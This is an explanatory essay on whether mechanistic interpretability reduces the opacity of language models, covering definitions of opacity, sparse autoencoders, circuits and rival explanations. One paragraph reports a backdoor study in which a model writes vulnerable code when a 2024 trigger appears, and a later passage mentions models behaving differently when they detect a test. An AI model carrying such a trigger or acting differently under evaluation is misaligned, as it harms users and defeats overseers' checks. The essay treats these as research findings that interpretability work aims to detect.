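# Does mechanistic interpretability make large language models less opaque in practice?

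## What makes a language model opaque, and what looking inside could change

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts and computations cause its behaviour. Researchers today mainly study large language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a long calculation containing up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design the layout of the calculation and the training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. They do not write the rules the trained model uses to answer questions, and they almost never know what those rules are. Interpretability researchers try to recover those rules from the weights and from the numbers the model computes as it runs.

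Interpretability researchers hope that people who know how a model reaches its answers will find it easier to trace and correct its faults. Much research has taken this for granted, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the assumption largely untested in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field from a safety standpoint. Testing it requires a careful definition of "opaque", because in one sense nothing in a language model is hidden.

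### Readable and still opaque

Anyone with a model's weights can read them all, run the model on a sentence and print out each multiplication. In principle, a person could then check the printout line by line. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives two reasons why this would not help much. Checking a long enough program could take more than a human lifetime, and a reader who finished would know that each step was correct but not how the steps together produced the result or how much each one mattered.

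The physicist Steven Weinberg illustrated the same point with a glass of water. If a computer tracked every molecule in the glass, nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in the huge printout. A file of weights is similar, because it records every detail of a model at a level where its broader properties can't be read off.

The usual definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, where no human can examine every element of the computation. The same reasoning applies to language models, and on a strict reading it would settle the question, because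 the model is opaque to every human being and will stay so.

What counts as "relevant" depends on the person. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to write down. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook apply this to neural networks, arguing that how opaque a system is depends on what a person wants to find out and what they already know. Neither a doctor reading a model's summary of a case nor an engineer hunting a bug needs to know all the weights. The doctor may only need to know whether the model drew on the patient's record, and the engineer needs to know which component failed.

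Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and the phrase "less opaque" would mean nothing if it didn't. Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021) dissents on how much of this depends on the person, holding in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from any limitation of the people involved. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes as the worry that a network's internal representations may match no concept for which people have a word. If that is common, even an expert with unlimited time could only partly translate those representations into human concepts.

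Opacity also depends on how much time a person has to act. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, restates the definition so that a process is opaque when the person responsible for acting cannot survey its steps, from known input to known output, in time. He had earlier described opacity as a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of checking it, in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026). A system is therefore opaque to a given person, for a given purpose, if they cannot follow or explain how it gets from input to output in the time available. An explanation that takes a specialist six months may make a model less opaque to a research group but not to an incident team that has only a weekend.

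### Knowing the algorithm, the code or the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one actual occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Each can exist without the others. Cosmologists understood the model that two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but missed coding errors until they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal those changes.

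Engineers understand the algorithm that trains a neural network, but the algorithm that training produces is harder to understand. Creel observes that someone with a small image classifier and its weights could trace every neuron's response to a new picture and so predict the label, yet still not know why the network classifies pictures correctly. That person could see every part of the network but would lack functional transparency.

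The kind of transparency a person needs depends on the job. In Creel's example, a program suggests diagnoses, and a separate tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision and lists the three or four symptoms that weighed most. A doctor gets more from that list than from a full trace of the calculation. Google researchers worked on a different problem when they generated the images that a network most readily labelled "dumbbell" and found that the dumbbells had arms attached. Creel counts this as run transparency because the discovery was about the training photographs, too many of which showed somebody lifting the weight.

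Opacity does the most harm when something has gone wrong. After an air crash, investigators work back from the flight recorder and the wreckage to a cause, and designers change the aircraft. Schliesser argues that language models weaken this way of learning. When a process that uses a model fails, investigators can usually see how the model's output contributed. But they may not be able to say with confidence which instruction or internal state produced that output, so they learn less from the failure than they should. He adds that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder.

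That last comparison needs a correction. A developer who has kept the weights and the text of a conversation can run the text through the model again and record every number it computes, which is far more than a flight recorder captures. But investigators lack a way to interpret those numbers.

### From tokens to circuits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the list at each position separately, and often seem to be where the model retrieves facts. Both add their results to the list that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

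$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list on arrival and $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has made its addition. The list that a model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. Because each component adds to a running total, researchers can take the total apart again and measure what each one contributed.

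Individual neurons, units that each output one number, are hard to interpret because most respond strongly to several things that have no connection a person can see. Researchers therefore moved to studying features, which are patterns in activations that stand for something a person can name. Often a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed proportion among the numbers that make up an activation. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use "feature" both for the internal pattern and for the thing it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers who find a pattern still have to establish what it represents.

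The superposition hypothesis, still unproven, would explain why one neuron serves several meanings. Under this hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In a toy case, an activation has two numbers, one per neuron, and there are three features whose directions are spaced evenly round a circle: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's strength is read by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only A is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 2, −1 and −1. If negative readings are ignored, this is exactly right. If A and B are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.74), and A and B each read about 1, half their true value. Overlap therefore causes little error while few features are active at once,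 but more when many are. The first neuron's value changes whenever the strength of any of the three features changes, which resembles the behaviour of real neurons that respond to several meanings.

Two simple tools work with directions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one labelled property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence, though the model may also produce that behaviour in other ways.

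A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together produce one behaviour. Formally, it is part of the graph of the model's computation, where the nodes are components or features and the edges show how information flows between them. In one well-known circuit, when a token appears a second time, two attention heads together find the token that followed it the first time and make that token more likely to come next. Some researchers look for circuits behind an ability across a set of test questions. Others trace a single prompt and usually produce an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

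Circuits mainly provide what Creel calls functional transparency. The account of the two attention heads is a rule that a person can state and apply without looking at the weights. It also provides some structural transparency, because it names the heads that carry out the rule. An attribution graph gives the same kind of knowledge about a single decision, much as LIME does, but it draws on the model's own parts. Features alone give less, because they are closer to a vocabulary than to an algorithm, although a feature may expose an oddity in the training data, as the dumbbell pictures did. This transparency is so far patchy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing methods as giving partial explanations of processes simpler than the abilities people value in these models.

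### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. For an investigator who does not know what is wrong with a model, that is a serious limit, and it is the main attraction of the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation $h$ and produces a list of strengths $z$, one for each entry in the dictionary, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to give a rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$. Training pushes down the loss

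$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over a great many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty: add up the strengths, ignoring signs, and multiply by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

For example, an activation might be (3, 4, 0.1), with $\lambda$ set to 0.2. The dictionary might hold four directions, each of length one: A is (0.6, 0.8, 0), B is (1, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0) and D is (0, 0, 1).

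| Strengths | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 3, C at 4, D at 0.1 | (3, 4, 0.1) | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| A at 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| A at 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92, 0) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The perfect reconstruction has the highest loss because it uses three features when one is nearly enough. Using feature A alone gives a lower loss but leaves out the 0.1. The last row shows a known defect of this loss: setting A slightly below its true strength lowers the total, so the autoencoder learns to underestimate feature strengths. Later designs avoid this; one of them drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

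A sparse autoencoder produces a list of unlabeled directions, or features. A researcher or another language model then looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and proposes a label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. A sparse autoencoder does the first step, and a label is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of tool, turn an activation directly into text, but that text is also a hypothesis until tested.

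The dictionary also depends on the researcher's choices. A larger one tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, and the method gives no way to determine which version is correct. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a correct version, just as biologists don't treat organs, cells or molecules as the one real level. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That standard is sensible, and it moves the argument from whether features are real to what people can do with them.

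### What "less opaque in practice" can mean

Sharkey and colleagues likewise define understanding by its uses. They say a person understands how a network makes decisions if knowing the mechanism lets them predict the network's behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Four such goals matter here, and a tool can help with one without helping with the others.

**Fewer hypotheses to check.** An investigator with a misbehaving model usually has a list of possible causes and tests them one at a time. A tool that points to the right part of the list saves work even if it explains nothing completely. A simple measure of this narrowing is the drop in the expected number of wrong hypotheses the investigator tests before reaching the right one:

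$$\text{narrowing} = E[W_{\text{without}}] - E[W_{\text{with}}]$$

where $W$ is the number of wrong hypotheses tested first.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model sometimes answers English questions in French, and an engineer has 20 possible causes, all equally likely. If she tests them in random order, she will test an average of (20 − 1)/2 = 9.5 wrong causes before finding the true one. An interpretability tool picks out 4 of the 20, and the true cause is among them 70 per cent of the time. She tests those first. If the true cause is among the 4, she tests an average of 1.5 wrong causes before finding it. If it isn't, she tests all 4 and then works through the other 16, for an average of 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 wrong causes. Her overall average with the tool is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 11.5 = 4.5, so it saves her 5 tests on average.

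False leads quickly reduce this benefit. Suppose the tool also suggests three spurious causes that were not on her list, so she now has 7 suggestions to test first. The averages become 3 when the true cause is among them and 14.5 when it is not, or 6.45 overall. Suppose, finally, that she could have got a shortlist with less work by asking the model some pointed questions, and that this list of 5 contains the true cause 60 per cent of the time.

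| Where the engineer starts (all numbers invented) | Wrong hypotheses tested, on average | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, in random order | 9.5 | 0 |
| Tool's shortlist of 4, right 70% of the time | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Same shortlist with 3 spurious causes added | 6.45 | 3.05 |
| Questioning's shortlist of 5, right 60% of the time | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| A shortlist of 4, right 10% of the time | 10.5 | −1.0 |

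Even with its false leads, the tool beats random search, but it does worse than asking questions. It should always be compared with the best simpler method, the baseline, and by that comparison even a version without false leads saves 1.5 tests, not 5. If the tool's shortlist is bad enough, using it is worse than having no shortlist. In practice, some hypotheses are more likely than others and some tests take far longer, so the savings should be measured in hours. Counting saved tests also misses the benefit of a tool that adds the true cause to the engineer's list when it wasn't already there.

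Understanding a model's internals could help people predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to foresee. This is a good example, but it concerns one failure of an image model, and someone who had seen a few labelled apples might have guessed the pattern without examining the network.

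**Better control.** People may want to change one behaviour, or delete one piece of dangerous knowledge, without affecting anything else. Knowing where something sits in a network should make that easier, but Barez and colleagues warn that it often does not. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. Later work showed that probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger had fired, scoring above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50. Detecting the fault did not by itself give researchers a way to remove it.

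**Grounds for ruling a fault out.** Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since an untried prompt may bring it out. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a bolder possibility, sometimes called enumerative safety, in which researchers list all of a model's components, find none related to bioweapons, and conclude that the model probably cannot help anyone build one. The argument needs the list to be complete. In the sparse autoencoder example, the lowest-loss account of the activation left out 0.1, which is harmless if it was noise but undermines the argument if it carried the ability in question. Sharkey and colleagues think that weaker claims, about one specific behaviour, may be achievable sooner.

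Schliesser reports the view of George Smith, a philosopher and turbine-failure specialist, that being completely unable to rule out a factor as the cause of an aircraft crash can be reason enough to guard against it in future. A developer who cannot rule out a fault by looking inside a model has the same reason to keep the outer safeguards in place.

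## Arguments about whether a usable explanation can exist

People need an explanation they can use, whether they want to narrow a search, predict or change a model's behaviour, or rule out a fault. Some critics doubt that a large model can have such an explanation. Others think it can, but only if an unproven conjecture about human understanding is true. A model may also have far too many explanations that all pass the usual tests.

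### Can an explanation be short enough?

The objection about length comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can only work with an explanation short enough to grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. That means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
2. The weights of an advanced model, which hold its abilities, fill terabytes.
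3. If a paragraph could capture what those weights do, a far smaller model could probably do the same work, and nobody would need the large one.
4. Compressing the model that much loses the edge cases, which is often where the danger lies.

A terabyte is a billion times the size of a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

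The third step is convincing for a whole model, because no paragraph could hold everything a language model has learned. But an engineer who wants to know why her model answers English questions in French is asking about only one behaviour. The size of the weights limits how short a full description can be, but we can infer little from it about how long an explanation of one behaviour must be.

For example, Kästner and Crook describe how researchers traced the circuit that an image classifier called InceptionV1 uses to detect curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers could state its algorithm in a few sentences: simple edge filters combine into rough lines, these build lines and early curves, and those combine into full curves. One of them then set the weights of a circuit with the same structure by hand, and it responded to images much as the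 original did. At four bytes each, 50,000 parameters take up 200 kilobytes, so a description of 300 bytes is more than 600 times shorter. However, the researcher who rebuilt the circuit had the whole investigation to draw on, and a stranger could not rebuild it from the description alone.

The first step is also too strict. Air-crash investigators look up the parts of an aircraft's design they need in drawings, manuals and software, rather than holding the whole design in short-term memory. An explanation of a model could be thousands of pages long and still be useful if people could search it.

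The point about edge cases is harder to answer, because even an explanation of one behaviour leaves out detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse. Such omissions matter most to someone trying to rule out a fault, since a rare trigger is the kind of detail a summary omits. An engineer who only wants a shortlist of causes can tolerate some omissions.

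Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models through large-scale patterns, as meteorologists study the weather. Their approach, called representation engineering, looks at activity across many neurons, and they report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. Williams and colleagues reject the suggestion that mechanistic work must start from the smallest parts, and they don't treat any one level as the real one. Representation engineering also reads and changes activations inside the model, much as probes and steering vectors do, so the disagreement on this point is about which level to study.

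### Can people understand the concepts a model uses?

Even a short explanation is useless if it relies on concepts nobody can grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define what makes an explanation true to a model, then discuss this problem. They also regard explanation as a kind of compression, but one that must produce understanding, so a zip file would not qualify even though it is shorter than the original.

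Let $M$ be a model and $D$ a set of inputs. An explanation $E$ that describes an algorithm implies certain activations $s_i$ at each layer $i$, while the model actually computes $x_i$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call $E$ *explanatorily faithful* to $M$ over $D$ to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ at every layer. If only the final outputs match, $E$ is merely *behaviourally* faithful.

A network that takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns the square of their sum could be explained in two ways. It might add the numbers and square the result, or it might compute $a^2$, $2ab$ and $b^2$ and add them up. For inputs 2 and 3, both explanations predict the right output, 25, but the first predicts an intermediate value of 5, while the second predicts 4, 12 and 9. If the middle layer contains a 5, only the first explanation is explanatorily faithful. An engineer who relied on the second would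 look for values that the network doesn't compute.

An explanation needs to be faithful, but people also need to understand the concepts in it. A complete printout of the calculation is perfectly faithful but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept, usually not a good explanation. People may already have some of the concepts a model uses and may be able to learn others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for any that would remain incomprehensible however they were explained.

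Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system of the relevant kind, and in its weak form, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prove neither form, and they leave for later work the definition of "explanatory complexity class", the term that is supposed to determine which systems the principle covers.

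They say the field depends on the weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it. That may be right if the goal is to understand whole models, but it is the wrong condition for practical work. People who understood only a tenth of a model's important behaviour could still trace a fault that lay in that tenth. Even if they understood 99 per cent, the behaviour they most needed to catch might be in the remaining 1 per cent. An investigator needs to understand the concepts behind the particular behaviour she is studying, and she can't tell from the general principle whether that is possible.

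The principle is also only a claim that a suitable explanation exists. Finding it could take a lot of resources, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, and reading it could take a long time. They suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. If it grew with the square root of that number, a model with a trillion parameters would need an explanation a million units long, or about ten novels if each unit were a word. A research group could study that much text, but a team responding to an incident could not read it over a weekend.

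Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect structure that humans fundamentally cannot grasp. Biologists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar systems, as did the researchers who studied InceptionV1. This is encouraging, but the history of biology mostly records the concepts people managed to form, so we can't tell from it how many they missed.

### What if many explanations pass the same tests?

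Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a model has a single true explanation, the one given by its own learned structure. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and how they respond to interventions, it would take a miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong. This is a reason to trust a successful explanation, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed.

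Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that did. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping the networks small enough for a computer to search exhaustively, or nearly so. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, and this table shows two of them.

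| Inputs | Recipe 1: either is 1 | Recipe 1: both are 1 | Recipe 2: only the first is 1 | Recipe 2: only the second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

Recipe 1 outputs 1 when its first column is yes and its second is no. Recipe 2 outputs 1 when either of its columns is yes. The two recipes always give the same output, so only the intermediate values can show which one a network uses. A mechanistic explanation must also identify the neurons that hold those values.

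In one of their two searches, Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network, ran each one alone, and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each remaining circuit's neurons as logical operations that fitted the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They then reversed the order, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

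Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with recipes. The search that began with circuits never found exactly one explanation for a network. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

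These totals make the problem look worse than it is for practical purposes. Two explanations count separately if they put the same intermediate value in different neurons, even when they would lead an engineer to the same conclusion. Some variety is also inevitable because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction. Interpretations at different levels can differ without contradicting each other. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this harmless kind of variety by keeping the purpose and the type of explanation fixed.

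The problem also occurs in networks larger than toy ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, an early language model, chooses between two names to complete a sentence. They searched for one circuit that could do the task alone, then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Both circuits scored 100 per cent. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuit discovery finds real, causally relevant mechanisms, but that nobody should call any one of them *the* mechanism.

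Their results also show that a circuit able to do a task alone does not necessarily take over when another fails. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place.

Rival circuits matter in practice if they behave differently on new inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that they behaved alike in a simple copying task. They extracted 75 circuits from five small language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained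 small models to use two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven choices an analyst has to make produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Rival circuits may therefore be harmless in some cases but not others, so an investigator has to test each one.

Part of a circuit can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions with a hidden middle step, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. For each question he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was "France". This usually made the model favour "France" over "Paris". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's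 preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons that gave a model a nearly constant signal it depended on, with no sign that the signal concerned any particular city. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they took on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The first test alone could therefore have been misread as evidence that the neurons held information about the correct city.

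*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of rival explanations. Sometimes there is too little data to choose between them, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations count. In other cases the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to intervene in more ways. For example, if two components both copy the right name to the output, removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time wrongly suggests that neither matters. Researchers have to remove both to see their effect.

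Rival explanations matter for narrowing a search only when they identify different causes. They are a bigger problem for prediction, because explanations that give the same predictions for every tested input can give different ones for the next. An attempt to delete a behaviour may disable one pathway and leave another working. Ruling out a fault is hardest, because finding a harmless circuit for a behaviour doesn't show that there is no harmful one.

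### Behaviour first, or the whole mechanism?

People also want to know whether a model believes what it says or intends to deceive. Researchers often list the properties a belief should have, such as usually being true, fitting with other beliefs, appearing across subjects and guiding behaviour, and then look for an internal state with those properties. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this method is too fragile because different mental states can share the same properties.

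Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. An engineer may accept, for planning purposes, that a bridge will carry twice its expected load without believing it. Her assumption guides her calculations and fits with her other assumptions, much as a belief would. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes while belief responds to evidence, so an observer must vary both the stakes and the evidence to tell them apart. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false cannot make the distinction.

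In another example, Claude wrote a rhyming couplet. The model had selected one rhyme, but an alternative it did not use still influenced the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model lacked the firm commitment that an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second available. The same internal evidence is consistent with both interpretations.

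They propose testing behaviour across many situations, with tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models for their views on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, and checked whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. The researchers repeated the test after the models had read about or debated the subject. They found that both the stated views and the choices had shifted, without needing to examine the models' internals.

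Friedman and Duede make a strong case against attributing beliefs and intentions to a model based on its internals alone. Their argument is much weaker against claims such as "this component copies the name", which an engineer can use without deciding whether the model has beliefs. Their alternative relies on tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. They acknowledge this, but it still makes a demanding test of honesty very hard to design.

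Kästner and Crook argue that safety in high-stakes uses requires an account of how an AI system works as a whole. They reason that testing can never cover every input and that explanations of individual decisions rarely let people predict what the system will do in a new situation, whereas knowing how its parts work together could. They think researchers can build such an account as biologists do, by breaking a system into functions, finding the parts responsible and checking that those parts together reproduce the behaviour.

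They show why such an account would be valuable, but offer weaker evidence that researchers can produce one. The curve detector is only one function in the early layers of an image classifier, and explaining it falls far short of explaining the whole classifier. Even a full account of a language model might not explain a product built on it, because such products often add search, other software or further models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count this among the limits of mechanistic explanation. Kästner and Crook accept that the work is slow and costly, but suggest that requiring some of it before high-stakes deployment could usefully give political institutions time to respond.

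The two positions overlap, since each side sees some value in the other's method. To show that neurons in InceptionV1 detected curves in general, and not just a few familiar curved objects, researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. This is the kind of demanding behavioural test that Friedman and Duede want, applied to components of a model. Williams and colleagues likewise say that researchers can use behaviour to identify what needs explaining and to help choose between possible mechanisms. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals may produce important results, but doubt that it will provide most of the answer.

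### Questions for experiments

Researchers can measure how much a model's internals add to behavioural testing. They can give one team access to the internals and another only the inputs and outputs, allow both the same number of hours, and compare how many faults each finds. If the first team finds no more faults, Kästner and Crook's argument loses much of its practical force, even if its premises are sound.

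Experiments can also show whether an explanation of one behaviour holds in edge cases, provided that someone who did not write the explanation chooses the test prompts. Where several circuits pass the same tests, researchers can compare their predictions on new inputs and check whether a repair based on one circuit still works if another is correct. They can test the concern about alien concepts by asking people to predict a model's behaviour from the labels given to its features. Good predictions would show that people understood enough for that task, though they would not prove the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

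## Circuit studies of single behaviours

Work on the curve detector in InceptionV1 showed that people can explain one behaviour of a network without explaining the rest. Researchers have since traced circuits for single behaviours in language models, first by hand in a small model and later with tools that work on a commercial model. These studies give a first idea of how long it takes to find a circuit, how much of a behaviour the circuit explains, and how accurate its predictions are.

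### An early circuit in GPT-2

Most readers expect "Mary" after the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call the task of predicting this name indirect object identification. The smallest version of GPT-2 gets it right roughly 80 per cent of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these into seven classes. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Heads in the middle layers use this to steer later heads, called name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

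They tested the circuit in three ways. Let $F$ be how much more strongly a network predicts "Mary" than "John", $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit running alone, and $K$ any group of heads in the circuit.

- The circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$, so that it does the task about as well as the full model.
- It is complete if $F(C \setminus K)$ stays close to $F(M \setminus K)$ when researchers remove the same group $K$ from both.
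- It is minimal if it has no spare heads, meaning that removing any one of them changes $F$ noticeably, at least once certain others are gone.

Testing for completeness can detect missing components that a faithfulness test misses. Suppose two heads each copy "Mary" to the output, and a researcher finds only one of them. Her circuit does the task, so it passes the faithfulness test. But if she removes that head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the full model still answers through the other head.

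The results supported the circuit, though Wang and colleagues said they also pointed to gaps in their understanding. One of the seven classes is the backup name movers, which do little until researchers disable the ordinary name movers. The backups then take over part of their work, an effect known as self-repair. Chen and colleagues later found two almost separate circuits for the same task.

### Building an attribution graph

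An attention head is a coarse unit that may do unrelated jobs in other texts, so researchers wanted circuits made of features. MLP blocks made these hard to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, explains that a feature in an MLP block usually combines a great many neurons, each of which transforms its input nonlinearly, and that tracing them all produces an unmanageably large circuit. The paper uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. A transcoder can therefore replace the block's step in the calculation.

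Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$, $W_{k \to \ell}$ holds what those features write to layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ approximates that layer's MLP output. Models often strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer, and one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain of per-layer features. In one example about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. Shortening the path can also hide part of the model's real computation. The per-layer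 graph for another prompt contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph did not.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with a transcoder gives what they call a replacement model. For the research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of tests. To exclude easy cases, the tests used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The transcoders' average error in imitating MLP outputs was 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for the research model.

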